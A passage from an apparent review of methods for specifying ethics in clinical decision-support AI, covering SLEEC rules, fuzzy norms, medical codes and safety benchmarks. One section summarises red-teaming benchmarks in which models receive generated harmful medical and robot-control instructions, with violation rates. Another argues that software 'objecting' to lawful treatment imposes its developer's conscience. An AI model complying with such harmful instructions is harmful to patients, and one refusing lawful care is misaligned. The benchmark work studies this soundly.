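The team can now write a first rule and look for situations in which it goes wrong. The dressing robot's first rule is to open the curtains when the user asks. This respects her autonomy but exposes her if she is undressed, so the team adds an exception that keeps the curtains closed in that case and has the robot explain why. But being overruled in her own home might upset her badly, so the team adds a second exception that has the robot open the curtains if she is highly distressed, even if she is undressed.

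Each exception can create a new problem, so the team rechecks the rule after every change. Townsend and colleagues don't think anyone can list all the exceptions in advance. They would stop refining the rule when further changes no longer make the participants more confident in it.

The process can also end without a system, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome if the participants cannot agree or the system would need a capability that nobody can build or afford. In the refusal case, a hospital might reach this point if its records don't include patients' reasons for refusing treatment, because no rule could then distinguish a patient who refuses on religious grounds from one who is misinformed. The hospital would do better to buy software that reports the risk of death without making a recommendation.

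### The syntax, and rules for the refusal case

SLEEC rules have a fixed form that is close to English but precise enough for a computer to analyse:

```
when [event] and [condition] then [response] within [time]
  unless [condition] then [other response]
```

An event, such as a smoke alarm going off, happens at a particular moment. A condition depends on measures, which are facts the system can look up at any time, such as whether the user is undressed. By convention, event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter. The condition after "and", the time limit and the alternative response are all optional. A rule can have several "unless" clauses, and if more than one applies, the last one takes precedence. If that clause gives no alternative response, the rule does not apply.

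*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how to generate such rules automatically from a model of the system's goals. Medical practitioners, lawyers and ethicists then review the rules, which are easier for them to read than the model.

The following two rules for the refusal case are illustrative and do not come from any published rule set. The first determines the advice, and the second stops the system from prompting repeatedly.

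```
Advice rule
when TreatmentRefused then AdviseRecordingRefusal
  unless (not riskExplained) then AdviseExplainingRisk
  unless falseBelief then AdviseCorrectingBelief
  unless capacityInDoubt then AdviseCapacityAssessment

Silence rule
when TreatmentRefused then not RepeatRecommendation within 24 hours
  unless ((not riskExplained) or falseBelief or capacityInDoubt)
```

In the religious variant, the patient knows the risk, has no false belief about the drug and is clearly able to decide. No exception applies, so the system advises the clinician to record her refusal and does not repeat its recommendation for a day. In the rumour variant, the system advises correcting the rumour. The silence rule no longer applies, so the system may recommend the antibiotic again but does not have to. In the capacity variant, the system advises an urgent assessment, even if the patient also believes the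 rumour, because the capacity exception comes last.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) shows that these answers depend on how the system interprets "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she stays away if she is in Rome, but does not state it, and she might join remotely. Each exception should therefore state what to do when it applies.

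Troquard and colleagues also translate the curtain rule into formal logic, but their version makes the second exception depend on the first, so the user's distress matters only if she is undressed. This makes no difference for the curtains, because the robot opens them for a dressed user anyway. But clinicians and a programmer could agree on the wording of the advice rule and still expect different advice from it. If the programmer read its exceptions in the same way, the system would check for doubtful capacity only in patients who had not heard the risk and also had a false belief. A drowsy patient who had heard the risk and believed no rumour would have her refusal recorded as if she were competent.

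### Checking the rules against each other

Rules that seem sensible one at a time can contradict each other. In an example Calinescu and colleagues give from ALMI, a robot that finds a person on the floor must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. Another rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of the smoke alarm going off. If the alarm goes off just as the robot finds a person on the floor who does not assent, it cannot follow both rules.

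Suppose someone falls and tells the robot not to call, and then the smoke alarm goes off. The table shows when the robot could obey both rules, first with the original ban on calling and then with a shorter one.

| Alarm (minutes after the fall) | Smoke rule requires a call between | Permitted with a four-minute ban | Permitted with a one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | Never | After 1, up to 2 |
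| 1 | 1 and 3 | Never | After 1, up to 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | Never | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | After 4, up to 5 | 3 to 5 |

If the alarm goes off in the first two minutes after the fall, the robot has to break one of the rules, because the smoke rule's deadline for calling comes no later than the end of the ban. This can happen only if the ban lasts at least as long as the two minutes the smoke rule allows, so any shorter ban removes the conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest a one-minute ban.

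That repair has an ethical drawback because it shortens the ban from four minutes to one after every fall, and the great majority of falls involve no fire. Someone who has slipped, feels fine and doesn't want an ambulance loses three minutes of protection. The team could instead have kept the four-minute ban and added an exception for fires. People have to decide which rule should take priority, even when software has proved that the two conflict.

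A clinical rule set could easily contain the same kind of conflict. Suppose the team in the refusal case added a rule that the system must repeat its recommendation within an hour if the patient gets worse. The religious patient refuses at 9 a.m. and deteriorates at noon. The new rule requires a reminder by 1 p.m., but the silence rule forbids any reminder until 9 a.m. the next day. The clinicians would have to decide whether her refusal already covered the possibility of getting worse. If they thought it did, the system might report the new risk to the clinician without repeating the recommendation.

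*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks a set of rules for conflicts and three other kinds of fault. It translates the whole set into logic and searches for sequences of events that would satisfy every rule. If a situation triggers a rule that the system can no longer obey without breaking another, the program reports a conflict and highlights the clauses that cause it.

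A rule is redundant if removing it would change nothing. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and two others require it to give a signal at once and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. A robot that obeys the last two always obeys the first, so the first is redundant. Redundant rules do no immediate harm, but they make the set take longer to review, and somebody may later change one copy of a requirement and forget the other.

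A rule set is insufficient if a system could obey all of it and still do something the participants want to prevent. The two rules for the refusal case are insufficient because they let a clinician record the religious patient's refusal without anyone asking whether her belief allows some other treatment. The program can find such a gap only if a participant first describes the bad outcome, so it misses cases that nobody has foreseen.

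A rule set is over-restrictive if it rules out something the system is supposed to do. ALMI's fall rule has this fault too. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help for someone who may need it most. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban to responsive people, so the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person replies.

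### What happened when experts wrote rules

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which two engineers, a doctor, a lawyer, a psychologist, an ethicist, a philosopher and a safety analyst wrote rules and checked them with an early version of this program. The eight participants received a description of what each system could do and wrote 233 rules. The program found 40 problems in them.

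Writing in the formal language was slow and frustrating. The program did not flag simple mistakes, such as misspelt names or undefined events, so the participants often had to guess what was wrong. Its reports on conflicts listed the value of every measure at every moment, though only a few were relevant. Its reports on insufficient rules showed how the bad outcome could occur, but not which rules might need changing.

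Kolyakov and colleagues then improved the program and tried it with four people, including a doctor. All four understood and fixed problems faster with the new version, although part of the gain came from autocomplete. With only four people, the test is weak evidence of how well a hospital committee would use the program.

Feng and colleagues give more detail on what appears to be the same set of rules. They also count 233 rules from nine systems, but report 62 problems instead of 40 and list a third engineer instead of the doctor. In their account, the participants had already met to go through the rules by hand. The program still found 20 conflicts, each arising only in narrow circumstances, in less than a minute per system. This is good evidence that careful experts miss contradictions that a computer can find.

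Most of the problems were gaps. All nine rule sets were insufficient in some way, and the participants added a rule in 60% of the repairs, refined an existing one in 23% and deleted one in only 10%. Experts writing rules seem to leave things out more often than they contradict themselves. If so, the participants' list of bad outcomes is especially important, because the program checks the rules against it.

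The study has two weaknesses as evidence that the people affected should write the rules. The participants in Feng and colleagues' account were co-authors of the paper, though they did not build the program, and nobody in either list took part as a patient. ALMI does better on the second point because its designers chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

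Two of the nine systems are clinical tools. One monitors a patient's vital signs for emergencies and has 29 rules. The other, DAISY, helps to triage patients in emergency departments. The University of York says in *The DAISY project* that it developed the prototype with doctors and patients from hospitals in York and Scarborough. According to the University of Toronto's *DAISY (The Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted ED Triage)*, patients enter their symptoms and use connected devices to measure their blood pressure, pulse and temperature. An algorithm written by acute-care clinicians suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, which a clinician approves, amends or rejects.

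DAISY has 26 SLEEC rules with 20 exceptions between them. The patient monitor has more rules but only four exceptions, which suggests that triage raises many situations in which a simple rule fails. Feng and colleagues' program found one conflict, one redundancy and five gaps in DAISY's rules.

ALMI, a care robot, is still the best-documented example of the method. Calinescu and colleagues give its rules, the proxies behind them and the reasons for each repair. Feng and colleagues mostly give counts for DAISY and take their worked examples from a dressing robot. Nobody has yet shown in comparable detail how clinicians, lawyers and ethicists would write SLEEC rules for a system that advises on treatment.

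### When a proxy misses the value

A more serious objection is that a rule set can pass every check and still fail to protect the values it was written for. The program that looks for conflicts treats "humanAssents" as a symbol that is true or false, so it cannot check whether assent is a good stand-in for autonomy.

MedEthEx required that a fully autonomous decision be made with understanding and without pressure, and a patient's yes or no often doesn't show whether either condition is met. A system that detects only assent would treat a patient who refuses treatment for religious reasons the same as one who refuses because he is misinformed. It would also miss that a frightened patient may agree to an operation because she doesn't want to annoy the surgeon.

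Townsend and colleagues concede that rules about privacy may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves, and claim only that such rules can secure some of its main features. That is a reasonable aim for a robot that opens curtains, but it is less reassuring in the refusal case, where the right advice depends on the features that a simple proxy leaves out.

Supporters can reply that an explicit proxy can at least be corrected. ALMI's designers used assent as a proxy for autonomy, found that this failed for unconscious people, and added a second measure. The illustrative rules for the refusal case go further by replacing assent with separate measures for understanding, false belief and capacity.

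Decision-support software also has an advantage over a robot like ALMI, which has to work out for itself whether a person is responsive. The software can ask the clinician whether the patient seems able to decide. The clinician can use everything she has seen and heard, so the designers need fewer proxies. But each question takes time, and clinicians already ignore many of the alerts that interrupt them. If a clinician ticks "capacity not in doubt" just to close a window, her answer is another poor proxy for the patient's capacity.

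The measures need as much scrutiny as the rules. Suppose a designer sets "capacityInDoubt" to true whenever the record contains a psychiatric diagnosis. The advice rule would look fair to a lawyer or a patient who read it, but whenever a patient with such a diagnosis refused treatment, the system would send them for a capacity assessment. The prejudice would be in the definition of the measure, which reviewers might never see. Explicit rules make it possible to find this kind of fault, but only if reviewers can also read how the system decides whether each condition is true.

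### Fuzzy rules for vague conditions

SLEEC rules also require a yes or no for conditions that can be met to a degree. A person can be half dressed or fairly distressed, and a patient can partly understand her illness. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) therefore proposes scoring such conditions between 0 and 1 before the system acts on them.

For "dressed", each kind of garment has a score that reflects the user's own preferences. In the example, a dress scores 1, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and jewellery 0. The user also sets a threshold, here 0.8. A user wearing a shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed. One sock and a hat add up to 0.23, which is below the threshold.

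The robot judges whether a person is "highly distressed" from their age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It first works out how well each value fits each category, so a heart rate might be partly medium and partly high. It then applies rules such as "if the person is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". Each rule's weight *w* is the fit of its worst-fitting condition. Each rule also has a typical distress value *D*, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The final score is the weighted average, the sum of *wD* divided by the sum of *w*.

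In Assadi and Inverardi's worked example, the user's distress score is 0.635, above their cut-off of 0.6, so the robot treats her as highly distressed and opens the curtains although she is undressed. Two rules would be enough to produce this score, one for medium distress with a weight of 0.55 and one for high distress with a weight of 0.45.

This is better in one respect than a list of separate yes-or-no conditions, which cannot easily express that several moderate signs add up to a strong one. Users can also set some of the numbers themselves, so a person who feels undressed without a headscarf can have the robot take that into account.

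However, it does not remove the sharp boundary. The curtains are closed for a user who scores 0.59 and open for one who scores 0.61. The example score of 0.635 is closer to the typical value for medium distress than to the one for high distress, and it counts as "highly distressed" only because of the cut-off. Some boundary is unavoidable, because the curtains must be open or closed and a clinician must eventually accept a refusal or not. But choosing the cut-off is a value judgement, like choosing the threshold for an alert, and somebody has to justify it.

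Fuzzy scores do not solve the proxy problem either, and may make it worse. The patient in the refusal case has a dangerous infection, which would probably raise her temperature and heart rate. A system that inferred distress from these readings could classify her as distressed while she calmly explained her religious beliefs. Assadi and Inverardi present one worked example and no user trial, so there is no evidence yet of how often such errors would occur.

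The scores also make the rules harder to read. A lawyer or a patient can dispute the words "highly distressed" without any training, but to dispute the score they would need to understand how the categories overlap, how the rules combine and why the cut-off is 0.6. METHAD's graded inputs and weights had the same drawback. A hospital could reduce the problem by using fuzzy scores for only a few conditions and showing reviewers typical patients just above and just below each cut-off.

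## Taking the medical profession's code as the standard

A hospital that suspects its software of pressing psychiatric patients too hard needs a standard that the software's developers did not write, such as a professional code. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom, tells them in its consent guidance not to assume that a patient lacks capacity because of a mental illness, a belief or a decision they disagree with. A rule that sent every patient with a psychiatric diagnosis who refused treatment for a capacity assessment would be hard to reconcile with that guidance, even if the whole panel that wrote the rule had approved it.

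This is one reason to take the code as the ethical specification. Another is that codes are public and have withstood long debate. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847 and the World Medical Association its International Code in 1949, and both have revised them repeatedly. By comparison, the verdicts behind MedEthEx came from three people. The best reason is that codes already apply to the clinicians who use the software. If a system advised something the code forbids, the doctor would have to reject the advice or neglect her duty. So even people who would rather derive a specification from judged cases, or write it as rules, have reason to use the code as a limit on what the system may advise.

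Long debate has also changed what the codes require. The American code of 1847 said that a patient's obedience to the doctor's prescriptions should be "prompt and implicit". Software built to that standard would have pressed the religious patient in the refusal case until she gave in, whereas today's codes protect her decision. Supporters can fairly say that public criticism corrected the mistake, but doctors worked under the old rule for decades. Statements about AI change much faster. The World Medical Association rescinded its *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019) after six years.

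Codes also differ in how firmly they bind doctors. The General Medical Council can take away a doctor's licence. The American Medical Association is a membership body that many American doctors don't belong to, and the World Medical Association is a federation of national associations that does not license doctors.

### What the codes say

The American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics consist of nine sentences. Under them, physicians should give competent and compassionate care, be honest, protect confidences, make relevant information available to patients, and support access to care for everyone. The eighth is that a physician caring for a patient should regard responsibility to that patient as paramount. Guidance on what to do when a patient refuses treatment is instead in the association's much longer Code of Medical Ethics, which adds detailed opinions on subjects such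 as consent, privacy and care at the end of life.

The World Medical Association's International Code, last revised in 2022, is between the two in level of detail. It has separate provisions on refusal, informed consent, impaired capacity and emergencies, each a few sentences long.

The 2024 edition of the General Medical Council's *Good Medical Practice* is the easiest code to turn into rules, because it uses "must" for duties that doctors have to meet or justify not meeting, and "should" for duties that may not apply in every situation. A programmer could treat each "must" as a rule and look for exceptions to each "should". The Council also publishes separate, longer guidance on consent.

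Medical bodies' statements on AI mostly cover how doctors should use the software, with little on what it should advise. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) sets out a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect a patient's care. It also calls for patients to be able to refuse AI-mediated care where feasible, and for systems to respect patients' differing values and health beliefs.

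The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) announced an ethics paper on the same subject in August. RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) lists its four positions:

- AI must support the relationship between patient and physician.
- Physicians must renew their skills in caring for patients and learn to use AI appropriately.
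- AI should promote the physician's independent judgement, and recommendations that fit the patient's own needs and values.
- Physicians must work with hospitals and health systems to find and reduce bias.

According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the American College of Physicians (ACP) thinks AI should rarely act autonomously, and then only in simple, low-risk decisions where a clinician can still step in. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the College also wants patients to take part in decisions about fairness and oversight.

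The College wrote the paper because it found that existing guidance, including some 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines, gave individual doctors little help with individual patients. Its own positions are still far from an ethical specification. For example, "Recommendations based on the patient's individual needs and values" would be a good heading for the refusal case, but a tester could not use it to determine whether a system had passed.

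### The refusal case under the codes

The table shows what each text requires in the three variants of the refusal case.

| Text | Religious variant | Rumour variant | Capacity variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Principles | Respect the patient's rights | Make relevant information available | Nothing specific |
| American Code, with opinions | Accept the refusal, even if she is expected to die | Assess her understanding and inform her accurately | Assess capacity and turn to a surrogate; in an emergency with no surrogate available, treatment may begin |
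| International Code | Respect a refusal that fits her values | Make sure she understands | Involve her as far as possible and work with a trusted representative; similar emergency exception |
| *Good Medical Practice*, with consent guidance | Respect her right to decide | Give the information she needs and check that she understands | Do not presume incapacity; if she lacks it, choose what is of overall benefit to her |
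| American College of Physicians on AI | Fit recommendations to her values | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The three longer texts agree on the main point in every variant, and they match the answers in the first section. This supports the specification drafted there, which requires the system to advise recording the religious patient's refusal, offer alternatives and stop repeating the recommendation. A hospital could defend each requirement by citing a published duty.

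The texts are much less help with the details that software needs. The silence rule in the previous section stopped the system from repeating its recommendation for 24 hours, but no professional code specifies that interval or any other. The General Medical Council tells doctors not to put pressure on patients to accept their advice, but somebody has to decide whether a second alert after six hours counts as pressure or a reminder.

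The line between a value and a mistake is also uncertain. Suppose the religious patient says that God will cure her infection. The doctor should respect this if it is a religious value, but correct it if it is a false belief about what will happen without the drug. The codes require both respect for values and adequate understanding, but do not specify which applies here. A sensible interpretation is that she must understand what her doctors expect to happen but need not agree with them, though another hospital could choose a stricter one.

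The capacity variant is hardest when the patient is too confused to decide, no relative can be found and treatment cannot wait. The American Code and the International Code both allow doctors to begin treatment without consent if she cannot take part in the decision. Under the International Code, doctors should also respect any preferences they know she has. She has just refused treatment, but it is unclear whether a refusal made while confused counts as a preference. The safest advice is probably to look quickly for anything she said or wrote while she was well.

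Medical bodies acknowledge that their codes do not answer every question. The Australian Medical Association's *AMA Code of Ethics 2025* (2025) says it can never "replace doctors' professional insight and judgement". The American Medical Association has begun to train physicians with clinical scenarios that apply its Code to AI, including a simulator built around a model that predicts death. Software developers will also need worked cases if doctors need them to apply the Code.

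### Duties that need a person

Medical codes are written for doctors, so some of their duties make no sense when a developer copies them into software, but others transfer easily. A system can make relevant information available by stating the risk of refusing an antibiotic, and it can protect confidences by limiting what it displays and to whom. It can also produce compassionate wording, which may comfort a patient even though nobody feels the compassion.

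The sixth American principle gives physicians some freedom to choose whom they serve, and the International Code allows a limited right of conscientious objection. Both protect a doctor's own life and conscience. Software has no life or conscience in the relevant sense, and a system that "objected" to a lawful treatment would in practice apply its developer's conscience to every patient in the hospital.

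Some of a physician's duties probably should not be transferred to software, even if they could be. The second American principle asks physicians to report incompetent colleagues. Software with access to every prescription could do this more thoroughly than any doctor. Yet the World Medical Association says that nobody should penalise clinicians using data that AI systems collect about them. Doctors might also stop confiding in a system that advises them if it could report them.

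Accountability is the professional duty that most clearly depends on a person. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* argues that language models cannot be accountable because they have no moral agency. In 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The World Medical Association holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, but it wants developers and hospitals to share legal liability. The American Medical Association has also issued a report on that question.

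A developer can still make such a duty testable by asking what the accountable person needs from the software. A doctor who must answer for a decision needs to see why the system gave its advice, be able to overrule it, and have a record of what it recommended and what she did. The World Medical Association asks for all three, and a tester could check for each.

The code's physician-in-the-loop principle is harder to apply. A doctor can review an alert before acting on it, but only if the system raises one. If the threshold is too high and the system fails to flag a dying patient, the missing alert affects the patient's care without anyone having reviewed it. The only way to review missing alerts is to check afterwards which patients the system missed.

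### Turning a code into a test

MedSafetyBench, which Han, Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to test language models against the nine American principles. They used language models to write harmful requests for help in breaking a principle. In one, a user asks for a protocol for running unauthorised genetic tests on patients' samples. A model judge scores each reply from 1, for a clear refusal, to 5, for full compliance.

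*Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeats two criticisms from an earlier benchmark, that some requests are unrealistic and that all take the doctor's point of view. The genetic-testing request is an example of the first, because a doctor who planned to misuse samples would be unlikely to describe the plan as misuse.

To add the patient's side, Corbeil and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions that patients might ask, such as whether to stop taking insulin when blood sugar is low. A second model filtered the questions, and people reviewed the 466 that remained. Med42, a version of Llama 3 with further medical training, did worse than Llama 3 on the doctors' test (1.82 against 1.57, where lower is better) but better on the patients' test (about 2.0 against 2.2). The patients' test uses five policies that Corbeil and colleagues wrote, so it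 does not measure compliance with any professional code.

Even with better wording, MedSafetyBench would check only whether a model declines to do something plainly wrong. In a scenario like the refusal case, nobody asks for anything wrong and more than one response is defensible. A model could score perfectly by declining every request for genetic tests without consent, and still give the same advice for the religious patient as for the one who believed a rumour.

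*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) extended the method to models that control a simulated hospital robot. Nakao and Takemoto generated 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, had GPT-5 confirm that each violated at least one American principle, and gave them to 72 models. On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Instructions that sounded plausible, such as changing a device's settings, were harder for models to refuse than openly destructive ones. Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every instruction in a harmless form to keep models from passing by refusing everything.

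The paper's examples show that the principles decide little by themselves. There is one example for each of the nine categories, and in eight of them GPT-5 found a violation of the eighth principle, that responsibility to the patient is paramount. This principle is broad enough to cover almost any harm, so it leaves most of the specification to whoever applies it. In one of the eight, a user tells the robot to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, which is wrong if the user is a visitor but possibly right if the user is the patient's doctor. The principle does not mention devices or who may adjust them, so GPT-5 had to supply the rule.

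More specific rules give a more exact test. For *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) extracted 194 articles from six sets of Chinese rules on human reproduction, kept 168, and had a language model write scenarios in which someone might break one of them. After two ethicists removed faulty items, 986 questions remained, 906 open-ended and 80 multiple-choice. One article allows a single donor's sperm to be used for at most five women. Anyone can check an answer against that limit, which is not true of a duty to be compassionate.

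Xu and colleagues gave the questions to eight models in mid-2025. They counted an open-ended answer as risky if it misstated the rules, encouraged something illegal or unsafe, or left out a necessary warning. The large version of DeepSeek-R1 gave risky answers 3.75% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.75%, GPT-4 Turbo 16%, and a much smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 29.91%. Because all eight models are now old, the range of these rates matters more than which model did best.

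Several models also gave inconsistent answers to two questions about the same five-woman limit. Xu and colleagues conclude that all the models were poor at citing the rules behind their advice, but this seems too harsh on the large DeepSeek-R1, which earned the mark for citation in 736 of its 906 answers, compared with seven for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that left out the rules could often recite them when asked directly, so a hospital that wants advice to cite the code should ask for this explicitly and test whether the models do it.

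This exactness makes the test valid in only one country. The Chinese rules limit egg donation to eggs left over from a woman's own fertility treatment, while many other countries let healthy volunteers donate, so a model could fail the test for an answer that would be correct in London. Some of the source texts are also laws, including China's Civil Code, so a high score shows that a model follows the local rules but not whether those rules are good. The scores also contain some error, because the automated scorer was right about 88.5% of the time.

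### Placing a code in a model's instructions

A hospital that cannot retrain a language model can still put a professional code in the model's standing instructions. Developers use the term "constitution" for a written set of principles that guides a model through such instructions or through training. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tests what difference the choice of constitution makes.

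Yang and colleagues gave ten open models four sets of instructions. The first was a plain request to be a helpful assistant. The second used the American Medical Association's Principles, and the third used the World Health Organization's (WHO's) guidance on AI for health, which stresses autonomy and fair access. The fourth was a short safety prompt to do no harm. Each model answered 400 clinical dilemmas, which the researchers had generated with Claude and reviewed by hand, and 400 questions from a public medical-ethics benchmark.

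The other nine models scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of the four principles. The final score is the average of these points. The panel matched three human annotators better than a single model judge did.

On the dilemmas, the average scores were 1.66 with no constitution, 1.72 with the American Principles, 1.73 with the WHO text and 1.65 with the safety prompt. Eight of the ten models scored highest with the WHO text, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25, while the American Principles raised it to 1.67. Without that model, the WHO text raised the average score by about 0.10 and the American Principles by about 0.05. The American Principles lowered no model's overall score on the dilemmas, though three models lost between 0.01 and 0.03 on the public questions.

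Yang and colleagues do not explain why Llama-3-8B did so badly. Its scores fell on all four principles, including beneficence, which barely changed for the other models. The same text did not lower its scores on the public questions. This looks more like a small model failing to answer some dilemmas properly than a change in its priorities, but confirming that would require reading its answers.

The WHO text's success is also less impressive than it looks, because the scoring gives credit for what the text emphasises. Most of its advantage came from justice, where the average rose from 1.36 to 1.53. One justice criterion is whether the answer considers vulnerable groups, accessibility and economic constraints, and a model whose instructions stress fair access is likely to mention it.

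Suppose a model gives excellent advice about the religious patient, who has an infection that is not contagious. The answer gets full marks for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. For justice, it gets 2 points for avoiding prejudice and none for the other two criteria, because it does not discuss resources or access. Its justice score is 2/3, and its overall score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2/3)/4, or about 1.67. Adding a paragraph on fair access to antibiotics could raise the overall score to 2.00, more than three times the average gain from the WHO text, without changing what the clinician should do. None of the twelve criteria covers whether the recommendation itself is right.

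MedConstBench shows that putting a code in a model's instructions changes what the model talks about, and that the same text can help one model and harm another. It does not show that the code brings the model's decisions closer to its provisions. A better test would compare the model's recommendations with particular provisions, for instance by checking whether a model given the American Code stops pressing competent patients to accept treatment they have refused.

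All ten models are small or old. The largest has about 34 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B dates from 2024. Yang and colleagues separately tested a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, which scored 1.82 on the dilemmas with no constitution and 1.84 with either the American or the WHO text. More capable models may benefit less from a constitution, or the scoring scale may leave them little room to improve.

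Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a constitution for each model separately. Their procedure rejects any text that lowers the score on any principle by more than 0.1, then picks the one that scores highest on the principle the hospital cares about most. Testing with 30 dilemmas gave the same choice as testing with all 400 about nine times out of ten, so a hospital can take this precaution against a collapse like Llama-3-8B's with little testing. But the procedure treats the code as one option among several, to be kept if it raises the score. Someone who regards the code as the standard would keep it and change the model.

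### When professional and general ethics conflict

A model that receives a code of medical ethics in its instructions already has other values from its training. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, point out that the same model may translate a novel, draft a contract and advise on an infection. The professions that do this work each have their own ethics, but the developer has usually trained the model on general values such as fairness and avoiding harm. These can conflict. For example, a doctor's duty to keep a patient's secret can conflict with the general duty to protect someone the patient threatens.

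In Asscher and Musolesi's account, a model's response depends on its professional ethics, its general ethics, the details of the situation, and which ethics has priority. Scholars disagree about priority. For the view that general ethics comes first, Asscher and Musolesi cite the translation scholar Andrew Chesterman, who holds that professional ethics must be subservient to general ethics, and the philosopher Benjamin Freedman. But the words they quote from Freedman, that professional morality places professional values higher, suggest the reverse. Asscher and Musolesi take no side and describe a range of compromises.

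One of their examples is a patient who refuses treatment, where a model may favour either her autonomy or the physician's duty to promote her welfare. Under the American code of 1847, this was a conflict between general and professional ethics. The conflict is much smaller now because the professional codes also include respect for autonomy and protect a competent patient's right to refuse.

Their example of a scarce treatment fits current codes better. Suppose the patient accepts the antibiotic after all but needs the last intensive-care bed, and another patient would be more likely to survive in it. Her doctor's responsibility to her is paramount under the eighth American principle, while fairness may favour the other patient. Hospitals often have the treating doctor argue for her patient and somebody else allocate the bed. A single model that advises the whole hospital might have to do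 both jobs, and a rule to put "the patient" first doesn't settle which of the two patients it should favour. Giving the model separate instructions for each job would copy the hospitals' arrangement, provided the clinician knows which job it is doing.

Asscher and Musolesi propose a series of scenarios, each one step different from the last, to find where a model's advice changes. For the refusal case, a tester could keep the patient and her reasons the same and make the infection gradually more contagious. At some point the model would stop advising the clinician to accept the refusal and start recommending isolation or further persuasion. A single scenario could not reveal that point, and two models that gave the same advice about a harmless infection might give very different advice about a contagious one.

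They also sketch how a developer could move the point by further training, using the reward

*R* = *αR*<sub>prof</sub> − *βD*

*R*<sub>prof</sub> is high when the model follows the desired professional ethics, and *D* measures how far its behaviour has moved from what it was before. A larger *α* makes the model follow professional ethics more closely, and a larger *β* keeps it closer to its old behaviour. Asscher and Musolesi report no experiment with this reward, and they stress that somebody has to choose the desired threshold. The formula has no separate term for general ethics, which enters only through the model's existing behaviour. If the model already tended to doubt psychiatric patients, a large *β* would help to preserve that tendency.

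## Leaving value choices to the clinician and the patient

On the fourth view, a clinical decision-support system should set out the options and their likely consequences without deciding how to weigh them, and leave the choice to the patient and her clinician. Judged cases, expert rules and professional codes all settle that weighing in advance. But two people with the same cancer and prognosis can want different treatments, because one would endure a great deal for a few more months and the other wants to be comfortable at home. Neither is making a mistake that a panel of experts could correct.

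Even a carefully justified threshold can be wrong for a particular patient. The 6% threshold for operating on a possible ovarian cancer depended on an assumption about how much harm a needless operation does. A woman who dreads surgery twice as much as the calculation assumed would have a threshold roughly twice as high. If her risk were 8%, a doctor who followed the software would operate on her against her values.

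### Value-flexible design

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by survival. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall objects that the system applied the same value to every patient and did nothing to make doctors and patients notice that the ranking depended on a value, so they might take it for the correct answer.

McDougall thinks the patient's values should shape the ranking itself, and that it is too late to bring them in when the patient and her doctor discuss the list.

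McDougall calls her alternative value-flexible design. It builds on value-sensitive design, in which designers work out which values a technology affects, study the people involved, and build the technology to support those values. Those designers have mostly looked for values that a whole community shares, whereas McDougall wants each patient's own values to drive the result. She points to a simulation for urban development, where disputes are common, that let each group state what mattered to it and judge the plans on that basis. She also suggests that software that asked about the goals of treatment could prompt clinicians to involve patients in decisions, which few do consistently.

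Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that Watson only gives advice, and that the clinician and the patient still make the decision. He also thinks machine learning is better placed than an overworked oncologist to account for many different preferences. But he worries that if the patient's values enter the calculation, the advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical, which would make it a poor basis for a shared decision. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answers that she never opposed such systems and sees both risks and opportunities in them.

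Di Nucci is right that advice differs from a decision, though this matters less if clinicians tend to follow the advice. His worry about opacity is more useful, because a system that combined medical estimates and a patient's preferences into one number would make both hard to check. Even a ranking by survival isn't purely medical, since somebody chose survival as the criterion. Systems should keep medical estimates and preferences separate and show how each affects the result.

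### How a patient's weights change a ranking

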